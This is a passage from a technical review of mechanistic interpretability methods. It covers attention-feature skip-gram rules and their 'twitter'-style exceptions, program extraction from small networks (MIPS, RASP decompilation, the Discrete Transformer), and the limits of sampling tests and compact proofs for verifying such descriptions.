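A second "twitter" lowers the activation to 0.03, and a third reduces it to zero. If the input features were active at a strength of only 1, the two words would share the attention almost equally, and one "twitter" would cut the activation by about half. So "unless the text contains 'twitter'" is also a simplification, because it states a yes-or-no condition where the head computes a weighted combination.

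Putting the rule into English can change its meaning again. Friedman and colleagues describe it as matching URLs, except those that contain "twitter". The exception in their formal rule is broader, because it applies when "twitter" appears anywhere earlier in the text. For "a twitter user linked to http://video.cnbc.com", the English version predicts that the feature will fire, while the formal rule predicts that it won't. Running the network on that sentence would show which prediction is right.

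### Why the strongest examples can't show the exception

An explainer who writes a prose description from a feature's top activations would see a list of web addresses and write "the end of URLs". Texts containing "twitter" have low activations, so they don't reach the list. The explainer might notice that the word is missing, but most web addresses don't contain it. Friedman and colleagues found that between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain a distractor, their term for a word or feature that suppresses the rule. At 5%, ten random matching texts would include no distractor 60% of the time (own arithmetic), so the explainer can infer almost nothing from its absence in ten top examples.

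Adding random inactive texts to the prompt wouldn't help much, since few of them contain a web address. The explainer needs a text that matches the pattern but doesn't activate the feature.

A formal notation doesn't by itself reveal the exceptions that examples hide. Boggust and colleagues also had their explainer work from ten top examples per feature. Their notation can put patterns in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or require a context, but it has no operator for "unless", so even an explainer that found the "twitter" exception couldn't express it directly.

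The weights contain the exception even if no text shows it. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues take the strongest key-query pair and look for another key that attracts more attention from the same query but has a negative value score. This search needs no text, but it only produces candidates, so they also tested those on text.

The researchers took texts that match the skip-gram rule, found the word that most strongly activates the distractor feature, and added one to four copies of it at the start of each text. The average activation of the feature that the rule describes fell further with each copy. This is good evidence that distractors suppress features. It also supports the broader reading of the rule, because the added word is outside the phrase the feature normally responds to. The test covers only the first attention layer and has no control with a neutral word. A neutral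 word would also take some attention away from the original key, so part of the drop may be unrelated to the particular distractor.

Searching for exceptions is harder in a larger model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic split the attention scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of features in the same way, one prompt at a time. Their lists include negative contributions, but they still have to inspect the lists manually to find the important ones.

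### How common absence rules are

Friedman and colleagues give different figures for this in different places.

| Where | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | over a fourth | features with absence rules, as early as the first layer |
| Introduction | over a third | skip-gram features with at least one distractor, as early as the first layer |
| Results | the majority | skip-gram features whose weights contain a distractor |
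| Results, measured on text | 5–25% | texts matching the skip-gram rule that also contain the distractor |

The first three are counts of features, and the last is a count of texts. They could all be true, since absence rules become more common in later layers, so the share could be a third in the first layer and a majority across all layers. But the paper doesn't reconcile them, so the safest reading is that between a quarter and a half of the first layer's features might have a distractor, and probably more in later layers.

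The counts of features probably make exceptions sound more important than they are. A key qualifies as a distractor if its value score is even slightly negative, and there are 24,576 input features to search. As an illustration that isn't from the paper, suppose that five keys attract more attention from a query than the rule's key does, and that each has an even chance of a negative value score. The chance that at least one qualifies is then 1 − 1/32, or 97%. Many such distractors may hardly ever appear in the same text as the rule's own words. The 5–25% figure is a better guide to how often a description without exceptions would fail.

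### Scores for the skip-gram rules

To measure how well the rules predict activations, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from every head. For each feature, they took the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts with an activation of zero. They used half of each set to choose the rules and half to test them. (The appendix gives 150 of each, split three ways, which also leaves 50 of each for testing.) Each feature's description is a list of skip-gram rules, and it predicts that the feature fires if the text matches any of them.

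Longer lists of rules scored better. According to the abstract, around 100 rules describe a majority of features well, though the paper gives no threshold for "well". The researchers compared two ways of choosing the rules. One ranks them by scores computed from the weights alone, and the other uses a small set of texts to estimate how much each pair contributes to the feature's activation. The second method reached higher recall with fewer rules but had lower precision. F1 was generally lower in later layers, where features also needed more rules.

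The precision figures may be inflated because a list that never predicts firing gets a precision of 1. If half of all lists matched nothing in the test and the other half had a precision of 0.8, the average would be 0.9. Short lists are the most likely to match nothing, so they benefit most from this convention, which may also explain some of the first method's advantage in precision. F1 doesn't have this problem, because a list that predicts nothing has a recall of zero and so an F1 of zero.

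The choice of inactive texts matters more. As in detection, random ones rarely expose a description that is too broad, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision. Half of the test texts are also active, a far higher share than in ordinary text. Suppose, using invented rates, that a list catches 80% of a feature's activations and wrongly fires on 2% of inactive tokens. On 50 active and 50 inactive texts, its precision is 40/41, or 0.98. If the feature is active on one token in 1,000, the same list has a precision of about 0.04 on ordinary text. A list of 100 alternatives is especially prone to this problem because each alternative can fire by mistake.

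A stricter test would use near misses, as some tests of prose descriptions do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes texts on which the feature does not fire but a similar feature does. For the URL rule, the natural choice would be texts that contain both "twitter" and a web address. The scored lists would get these texts wrong because they contain only skip-gram rules. These errors can hardly affect scores on the existing test, since such texts have low activations and are rare in a random sample. The test therefore can't show how much absence rules would improve a description.

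Friedman and colleagues did not score prose on this test either. They base their claim that descriptions based on examples are often misleading or incomplete on the argument about distractors and on earlier work, including that of Huang and colleagues. A simple way to compare the two directly would be to use detection to score prose on the same 100 test texts. Adding distractor texts would also show whether prose misses the exceptions as often as they suggest. A person could write "the end of URLs, unless 'twitter' came earlier" after finding the exception in the weights, so much of the symbolic rules' advantage may come from using the weights rather than from the notation.

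### A hundred rules for one feature

A computer can check 100 rules against a text almost instantly, but a person has to read about 2,000 characters, at roughly 20 per rule (own estimate). Boggust and colleagues compared descriptions of other features and found a median length of 41 characters in their notation and 55 or 139 in prose, depending on the prose method.

One of the paper's example features has a longer list of rules and fires in various contexts to do with cars. Its strongest rules include "[vehicle] ... [sober]", "[vehicle] ... [cruise]" and "[truck] ... [seat]". An English description might be "cars and driving", which is far quicker to read but doesn't make clear whether "sober" counts. The list shows that it does, but the reader has to work out what the entries have in common. Grouping them as "[vehicle or truck] ... [sober, cruise or seat]" saves space but adds combinations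 such as "[truck] ... [cruise]", which someone would have to check.

Friedman and colleagues consider this list relatively simple to understand despite its length, because its entries don't interact. Exceptions make them interact. A distractor that draws attention away from one key also competes with every other key that the same query attends to, so a reader can no longer judge each rule separately. A rule can also fail because of other features on the same two tokens. As a hypothetical example, the researchers describe "[If] ... [then]" losing its effect when "If" comes much earlier in the text.

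In the first layer, each input corresponds to one token, so the brackets contain actual words. In later layers, they contain features of earlier layers, and a person can't understand "[feature 812] ... [feature 20,417]" (the numbers are invented) until someone labels both features. The labels could be prose, but then they would have all the problems of prose. They could also be rules about still earlier features, but if each of the two features needs 100 rules, that one line stands for 10,000 combinations (my arithmetic). These rules would also be only an approximation, because the method would have to ignore the layers between attention layers that process each token separately. A computer can still evaluate a rule about later-layer features, but it must first run the network up to that layer to find out which features are active, whereas Hayes and colleagues' programs need only the sentence.

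Other methods that start from the weights also have trouble with context. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) derive lists of words from the weights and keep only those that activate the feature when the network runs on them. These descriptions match or beat ones written from examples, but only for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. For other features, they warn that weights alone can mislead, so they trace which earlier tokens contributed to the feature on real texts and have a language model describe the pattern. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes the stronger view that descriptions based on activations are merely correlational, and proposes a method that needs neither texts nor a language model.

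The rules of Friedman and colleagues specify only whether a feature fires, so they cannot replace a head as they stand. Hayes and colleagues did replace heads with their programs, and the resulting models did better on question answering than models with the same heads deleted. Kamath and colleagues tested their pairs of features by changing them inside the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When the researchers removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

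That result supports a causal claim about a pair of features in a large model, but the claim depends on a prose label for one of them, "names of aunts and uncles". A reader who takes the label to include cousins would expect a different result from the same experiment. Describing only one pair is also a simplification. When the aunt is called Mary Sue, the heads match the name "Mary" with the token after "Mary" and, independently, match names of aunts and uncles with each other. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification", because several other pairs contribute.

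## Whole programs recovered from small networks

Hayes and colleagues' programs and Friedman and colleagues' rules each describe only one part of a language model. With much smaller networks, researchers have tried to turn the whole network into code. This makes the basic check simple, because anyone can run the network and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. The three projects in this section use synthetic tasks, such as adding binary numbers, sorting a list or checking that brackets balance. These tasks don't require a neural network, but researchers know the correct answers and usually know at least one short program that computes them.

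### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, an automatic method for turning recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a hidden state, which is a set of numbers, from each step to the next. If x_i is the item at step i, h_i the hidden state and y_i the output, then

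h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where f and g are small neural networks. A program for the whole network therefore needs only a formula for f, a formula for g and a loop.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly on a test of 65,536 examples. It then simplifies the weights. Stretching or rotating the hidden state doesn't affect the results if the change is reversed before the output, so a trained network's weights are one of infinitely many equivalent versions. MIPS picks a version in which many weights are close to whole numbers, and rounds those weights to the nearest whole number.

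Next, MIPS looks for a discrete state. The hidden state of a trained network often takes only a few values, though in principle it could take any. In the network for binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fall into four tight clusters, which represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. In other networks, the states lie on a regular grid. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once every state has a label, f and g are lookup tables. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and inserts them into a Python loop.

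MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. The researchers had already dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so this is a success rate for networks that make no errors on the test. They also gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of each task's inputs and outputs and asked it for a program. It solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. (The researchers made this comparison in early 2024, so it says little about current models.)

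MIPS failed in two main ways. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in a lookup table. A person could still see the formula behind the table, but the automatic search needed an exact fit. In other cases, such as finding the most common digit, the network stored information on a continuous scale, so there were no discrete states to label.

A task counted as solved only if the program gave the correct answer every time. This test checks only the program's outputs, and it compares them with the correct answers rather than with the network's outputs. The two comparisons give the same result on the test cases because the network also got them all right. The method uses the network's internal steps earlier, since the program's variables are labels for the network's own states, but Michaud and colleagues didn't separately score how well the program's steps match the network's.

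### A recovered adder and its paraphrase

This is the program that MIPS recovered for binary addition, rewritten with clearer names and without its redundant variables:

```python
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        p, q = first[i], second[i]
        result.append(carry ^ p ^ q)
        carry = carry + p + q > 1
    return result
```

The symbol ^ stands for XOR, so each output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits (the two digits and the carry) are 1. In MIPS's own code the carry is just called b, and the researchers had to recognise what it stood for. A fair paraphrase would be: "adds two binary numbers digit by digit, carrying a 1 whenever at least two of the three bits are 1". The table compares the two on some awkward cases. (The paraphrase and the comparison are own additions.)

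| Case | Code | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the digits | lowest digit first | left open |
| Two empty lists | stops with an error | left open: zero, nothing or an error |
| Nine digits each | stops with an error | adds them |
| Eleven digits each | ignores the eleventh | adds them all |
| 1111111111 + 1 | ten zeros | left open: ten zeros, or a 1 and ten zeros |
| A digit of 2 | outputs 2 and carries 1, if the other bits are 0 | left open, since 2 is not a binary digit |

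The code gives a definite result in every row, but some of those results have little to do with the network. The limit of ten steps comes from the loop that MIPS wraps around its formulas, and the training lists for this task had ten digits. The network would apply f again to an eleventh digit. Someone who read the code as a full description would wrongly conclude that the network stops after ten, which the paraphrase doesn't suggest. Anyone can easily check whether a detail like this belongs to the network by running both, in this case on eleven digits.

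Code can leave as much open as prose when a task allows ties, which addition does not. A program that finds the more common of two bits by comparing their frequencies gives them equal scores when there are as many 0s as 1s, and the description "returns the most common bit" doesn't settle that case either. One of the transformers in the next project learned this task, but the researchers excluded ties from the data, so no test result shows whether the network and the program treat ties alike.

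### RASP, a language built like a transformer

RASP is a small programming language from 2021 whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Other researchers had already written a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went in the opposite direction, from a trained transformer to a program. (This is a different Huang from the one whose team tested neuron descriptions.)

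Programs in their dialect start with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. They then use four operations:

- `select` gives every pair of positions a score, as an attention head does;
- `aggregate` uses the scores to average a variable over the current and earlier positions;
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like the layers between attention layers;
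- `project` turns a variable into a score for each possible next token.

If α(i, j) is the score for positions i and j, the average of a variable w at position i is

v(i) = Σ_{j≤i} a_ij · w(j), where a_ij = exp(α(i, j)) / Σ_{s≤i} exp(α(i, s)).

This is the same calculation a transformer performs, so the language can represent a trained transformer without first restricting its attention to yes-or-no choices.

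One recovered program copies a list in which no number repeats. Given "14 23 6 9" and a separator, the network has to output "14 23 6 9". The first `select` finds the position just before each token, and `aggregate` stores the token from that position, so the position of 23 now also holds 14. When the network has just written 14, the second `select` looks for a position that holds 14 as its previous token and finds 23, which the program copies. A special rule for the separator makes the copy start with the first number, and the program outputs an end marker when there is nothing left to copy. The program also shows why the numbers must be unique. In "14 23 14 9", both 23 and 9 follow a 14, so the previous token doesn't determine which one to copy.

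### From 16 million lines to three

The extraction begins with an exact translation. Huang and colleagues prove that a GPT-2-type transformer can be rewritten as a program in their dialect with the same outputs, provided that layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal state, can be replaced with a fixed linear operation. The program becomes far too long to read as the network grows. A network with one layer of four attention heads takes 56 lines, while one with four such layers takes 16,201,616. By the researchers' formula, each four-head layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. The last layer accounts for about 16 million lines (own arithmetic).

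The second step, pruning, attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. A constant replaces whatever used to pass through a closed gate. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method prunes large groups first and splits only the groups that remain. Both networks above had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. These programs average the tokens, use the averages as scores and turn the scores into a prediction.

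In the last step, the method tries to replace the remaining learned numbers with readable operations from a fixed library, such as "the two tokens are equal". This succeeded for 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the functions applied at each position. The rest are still tables of numbers or pieces of a neural network, which people have to interpret from plots.

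The program for strings of brackets nested at most four deep shows why this matters:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. The second line uses these shares to determine which symbols may come next. The researchers explain that another opening bracket is allowed only when the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets is less than four times the number of start markers. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share gives the length of the string. After four opening brackets, the shares are 4/5 for opening brackets and 1/5 for the start marker. Since 4/5 is not less than 4 × 1/5, the network doesn't allow a fifth.

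The number four, the only difference between this task and other bracket tasks, does not appear in the code. It is inside `element_wise_op`, which is still a small neural network. Huang and colleagues show that network's behaviour on 11 sample inputs and summarise the rule as inequalities. A computer can run the program, but the part a person most wants to read is a human summary, which needs its own test.

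### How closely the programs match

Huang and colleagues compare each program with the network rather than with the correct answers. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that mattered in training. This test is strict for sorting a long list, because one differing number makes the whole input a mismatch. It is much easier to pass on a task with a one-bit answer, where random guessing would match half the time.

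A program counted as faithful if it matched its network on at least 90% of inputs. Successful programs averaged 95%, so a typical one still differs from its network on one input in 20. The errors may also be concentrated in one part of the input range. Most tasks used input lengths spread evenly up to 150, so a program could disagree with the network on 30% of the longest third of inputs and still pass (my arithmetic).

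The comparison covers outputs, but the method also gives some evidence about internal steps. The program's variables come from the network's own computation, and each cut is a causal test of whether a connection matters. This is better evidence than a program written only to fit the outputs would give. However, the method also adds parts that weren't in the network, because it trains replacement constants to preserve the outputs and fits new functions when it splits up a layer.

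### When a short program turns up

Other researchers had conjectured that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Eleven tasks were algorithms, such as sorting. The other 17 used formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule), and the network had to list the symbols allowed next. The table shows the network that generalised best on each task.

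| Tasks | Network handles longer inputs? | Networks | Programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

The same pattern appeared between two networks trained on the same algorithm, counting from one number to another. Both were perfect up to length 50. At lengths from 101 to 150, one got 99.3% right and the other got 0%. The method found a program only for the first.

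Huang and colleagues see the failures as a finding about transformers. They think networks that don't generalise probably rely on tangled heuristics that have no short program. This is plausible, but part of the pattern comes from the test, because a program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those where a failing network behaves erratically. The researchers retested six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, requiring a match only up to length 50. Three of them passed. For the other three, erratic behaviour on long inputs can't be the only obstacle.

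For five formal languages, the network generalised but the method failed to find a program. One is the language of brackets nested at most three deep. The method found programs for depths two, four and 12, so the network for depth three, which was perfect at all tested lengths, probably has a short program too. The method failed there because its linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work. "No program found" can therefore mean that the method's assumption was wrong for that network.

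### A transformer trained to be readable

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid much of this difficulty by changing the network before training it. In an ordinary transformer, every part adds its output to the same shared vector, where many pieces of information overlap. In their Discrete Transformer, each part appends a single number to a growing list, and later parts take selected entries as input. An attention head can only copy a number from one position. All other arithmetic happens in a final weighted sum and in small modules that usually take two numbers and return one.

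Training can't easily make all-or-nothing choices from the start, because small changes to the network's weights wouldn't affect them. The Discrete Transformer starts with blends of the options and gradually sharpens them by lowering a setting called the temperature from 10 to 0.1. In a plain softmax, options with scores of 1 and 0 would get shares of about 52% and 48% at temperature 10, and 99.995% and 0.005% at temperature 0.1 (own arithmetic; the actual method also involves sampling). By the end, nearly all of each blend comes from one option.

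Zhang and colleagues can then examine each part separately. For an attention head, they test whether it nearly always copies from a fixed distance back, or from the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For an arithmetic module, they record inputs and outputs and run a program that searches for a formula to fit them. They combine the results into Python and simplify the algebra.

This makes checking much easier than in an ordinary transformer. A claim such as "this head copies the previous number" is true or false at each position, so a reader can check it by counting the exceptions. For a module with two inputs and one output, the reader can plot the output as a surface and compare it with the module's formula.

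One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Its recovered code contains the lines

```python
V3 = ((V1 + -0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) + -0.61
output = -0.56 * V3 + 0.17 * V0 + 0.10 * V2 + 0.07 * V1
```

where V0 is the current bit, and V1 and V2 are both the previous one, which two heads copied independently. For the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, these lines give 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014, which round to the correct answers (own arithmetic). The simplified formula is x_t + x_{t−1} − 2·x_t·x_{t−1}. It is easier to read and exactly right for bits, but it also returns −7 for the numbers 2 and 3, so "parity of the last two numbers" would be a bad paraphrase.

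Another network outputs the larger of the last two numbers. Its code treats the missing number before the start of the list as zero, so on a list that begins with −5 it returns about 0. Few people would predict that from the prose description.

The printed code differs slightly from the code the researchers tested, because they rounded the coefficients to two decimal places for print. The printed coefficients of the program that adds the last two numbers amount to x_t + 1.01·x_{t−1}. When the result is rounded to a whole number, it is wrong once the previous number is above 50 (own arithmetic), although the original program had a typical error of less than 0.0001.

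The Discrete Transformer's programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 0.99 on binary addition, 0.98 on balanced brackets, 0.67 on dividing by three and 0.02 on a simulation of a magnetic field. MIPS reached 1.00 on 21 of the 24 tasks, including binary addition. A carry can travel through every digit of a sum, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing a state along a sequence may require more layers as the sequence gets longer. That may explain why the recurrent network did better on binary addition. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle.

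These accuracies measure how well the final outputs match the correct answers. The researchers also fitted each internal part to the network's recorded behaviour, so this project uses both kinds of evidence. However, the benchmark leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search can't express, such as recognising palindromes.

The results are weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, because the design restricts which algorithms the network can learn. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic modules from the network that finds the larger of two numbers, it learned to use attention instead, pointing to the larger number and copying it. An unrestricted transformer might use either method or some mixture, and we can't tell which from the restricted network's code.

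### Several programs for one network

MIPS provides a clear case of two different programs for a single network. The network adds the last five numbers in a list. With the simplification steps, the program has five variables that store the last five numbers, and it adds them up. Without these steps, it starts from values such as 198 and 483 and contains lines such as

```python
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
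```

Yet the two programs return the same sums on every list of 20 whole numbers, which a page of algebra confirms (own calculation). In the second program, once five numbers have arrived, the variable e holds the previous number plus the one from four steps back. Both programs describe the same hidden state in different coordinates, so neither is more faithful, though the first is easier to read. The description "adds the last five numbers" fits both equally well because it doesn't specify what the network stores.

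MIPS also has to label its clusters. Four clusters can be labeled with two bits in 24 ways, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the labeling that gives the shortest program. This rule is sensible for readability, but a shorter program isn't necessarily closer to how the network works.

For the RASP programs, Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning on 21 networks with different pressures towards short programs, and kept every result that matched the network on more than 90% of inputs. For 10 networks, all of these results were the same program. For 17, including those 10, each result contained the published version's connections or was contained in them, so the programs differed only in how much they left out. The other four networks had results that didn't nest in this way. The agreement is reassuring, but every run started from the same translation and used the same pruning method, so it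 doesn't rule out an equally good program of a completely different kind, like the many rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for their tiny XOR networks.

The researchers also trained ten networks per task that differed only in their random starting weights.

| Task | Program found | Handles longer inputs | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
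| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| More common bit, three interleaved strings | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy backwards | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

For the task of finding the most frequent character, seven different pruned networks ran the same program, because the code doesn't record which head or layer performs the computation. The programs for copying tasks varied more, but they can all be right because they describe different networks. The table also slightly weakens the link between having a recovered program and handling longer inputs. The method found programs for 56 of the 80 networks, and 56 handled longer inputs, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other (own arithmetic).

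Zhang and colleagues produced different programs deliberately. One of their tasks simulates a spring, and the network normally learned the rule

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t.

When they hid the last two outputs from the network, it learned

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}.

The two rules are equivalent. The first rule, applied one step earlier, gives y_{t−1} = y_{t−2} − y_{t−3} + x_{t−1}, and substituting this into the first rule produces the second. With the same starting values, both rules give the same outputs, so distinguishing them requires a test inside the network. One such test is to change the stored value of y_{t−3}, keep the two later outputs fixed, and check whether the next output changes.

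### What the researchers say about language models

None of the three projects extracts a program from a language model. Michaud and colleagues call MIPS a modest first attempt and list transformers and much larger networks as future work. Zhang and colleagues describe their models as relatively small and say they have yet to extend the approach to larger ones. They would also have to train a larger model in their restricted form from the start, since the method can't be applied to a model that is already trained.

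Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express an entire language model, because the training data is so varied and includes grammar and knowledge of the world. But they think language models might still contain short programs for individual tasks. Their best evidence is the program for copying a list without repeats. Other researchers have found attention heads in language models that do essentially the same thing: they look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. No one has tested whether the method could extract such a program from a language model. The method also applies only to transformers that encode positions as GPT-2 does, and most current language models use other schemes.

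## Proving a description correct for every input

The recovered programs in the last section matched their networks on the inputs the researchers tested. A proof could also cover untested inputs, and Hayes and colleagues give formal verification as one reason to prefer programs to prose. The size of that advantage depends on what the proof is about.

### A proof about the code is not a proof about the network

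Ordinary program verification can only prove facts about the code, not whether the code matches the network it describes. For example, in the short program from the section on attention heads, every token gives all its attention to the first one. It's easy to prove that each row of the program's matrix adds up to 1 for every sentence, but the proof uses only the code, so it would still be valid if the real head did something completely different. Someone could also prove that the adder recovered by MIPS is correct for every pair of ten-digit binary numbers without looking at the network it came from.

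A proof of faithfulness has to include the network. If f is the component, g the program and D the set of inputs, the statement to prove is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D,

where ε is the largest error allowed. Proving this means reasoning about the weights, and tidy code for g doesn't make f any simpler. Together, the two proofs are powerful, because what is true of the program then carries over to the network. If g never returns more than 5 and ε is 0.1, then f never returns more than 5.1 on D.

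Hayes and colleagues offer no proof that their programs agree with the learned functions they describe. As Somani (2026) points out in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Hayes and colleagues judged the programs by aggregate measures, such as overlap and the quality of the altered model, and did not require exact agreement. Even a proof about the code alone would be difficult for programs that call grammar-analysis software, because it would have to cover that software too.

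### What random tests guarantee

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee with much less work. Suppose a program disagrees with its component on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent random tests all agree is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Tests, all in agreement | 95% upper bound on disagreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
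| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the rule as simple and very accurate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. FIND runs ten tests on each string function, too few to rule out a program that fails on a quarter of inputs.

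The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A description of the URL feature that leaves out the "twitter" exception might pass tests on a thousand random texts, but the guarantee would not help someone whose texts all mention Twitter.

The tests also have to be new. In a model the size of GPT-2, Somani searched for a small set of connections that could choose the right closing bracket, square or curly, with the others set to zero. One set chose correctly on all 256 prompts used in the search. If those had been independent tests, the error rate would be at most 1.2% with 95% confidence (own arithmetic). On 256 new prompts, the same connections failed nine times, or 3.5%. The search had selected them because they passed the original prompts, so passing those prompts was weaker evidence than passing independent tests.

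The bound applies equally to prose once researchers fix a reader and record its predictions. It costs more to obtain for prose than for a program, which runs almost for free, but at EleutherAI's 2024 prices for detection, a thousand yes-or-no answers cost only about 2.5 cents (own arithmetic). More importantly, the bound for prose holds only for that reader, so anyone who uses another language model, or reads the description themselves, has to test it again.

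### Compact proofs for networks that find the largest number

Researchers can guarantee something about every input by testing each one or by finding an argument that covers many at once. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much understanding a network can shorten this work. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention head and lacks the usual layers that process each token separately. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks answer 99.92% of them correctly on average.

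Each theorem gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all these inputs. The obvious program for describing the networks is Python's `max`, so accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network and the program agree. The theorems are therefore proofs about the network, but they allow some disagreements.

Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation can never return more than a network's true accuracy, whatever its weights. The researchers then run the calculation on the weights of a particular network. The calculation takes up nearly all of the proof, so they measure the proof's length by counting arithmetic operations.

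The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and requires no understanding of it. The shorter proofs use an account of how the networks work, in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. The 10 gets about 99% of the attention in the input (5, 5, 5, 10), but only about 53% in (9, 9, 9, 10) (own arithmetic).

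An attention head outputs a weighted average, so the "cubic" proof can cover many inputs by checking a few. For example, if the network is right on every input made up of 40, 3 and a final 12, and on every input made up of 40, 8 and a final 12, then it must also be right on (3, 8, 40, 12). The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, which makes the work proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. "Sub-cubic" proofs reduce the work further by treating all numbers well below the largest as a single case, represented by the worst of them.

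| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for parts that offset each other | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

All four rows average over the same 151 networks, so the lower figures reflect what the proofs leave out, not worse networks. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its figure is less than 5 percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the figure by another 25 points.

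The bounds also give some information about the explanation. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores more closely followed the pattern "larger number, more attention". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity. But a higher bound doesn't always mean more understanding. Across all the proofs, those that relied more on the explanation gave lower bounds because they discarded more of the network's detail.

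Brute force is feasible for inputs of four numbers. For inputs of 20, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%. Sampling would still give a tighter bound. These larger networks are right about 99.5% of the time, so 1,000 random tests would produce about five errors, which would put the 95% confidence lower bound at about 99% (own arithmetic).

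The proof still has two advantages over sampling. It has no 5% risk of being wrong by bad luck, and it bounds different groups of inputs separately, so researchers can work out a guarantee for any other mix of the same inputs, though that guarantee may be poor if the mix is very different. However, the proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round it. Gross and colleagues leave accounting for this rounding to future work.

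### How small errors ruin a guarantee

A short proof has to use the worst case for whatever it leaves out. In an invented example, one part of a network adds y to the score of the right answer and another part subtracts y, where y depends on the input and lies between −5 and 5. The two always cancel, but a proof that treats each part separately has to allow for the worst value of each, so it guarantees only that the score falls by no more than 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before they take the worst cases. This accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table.

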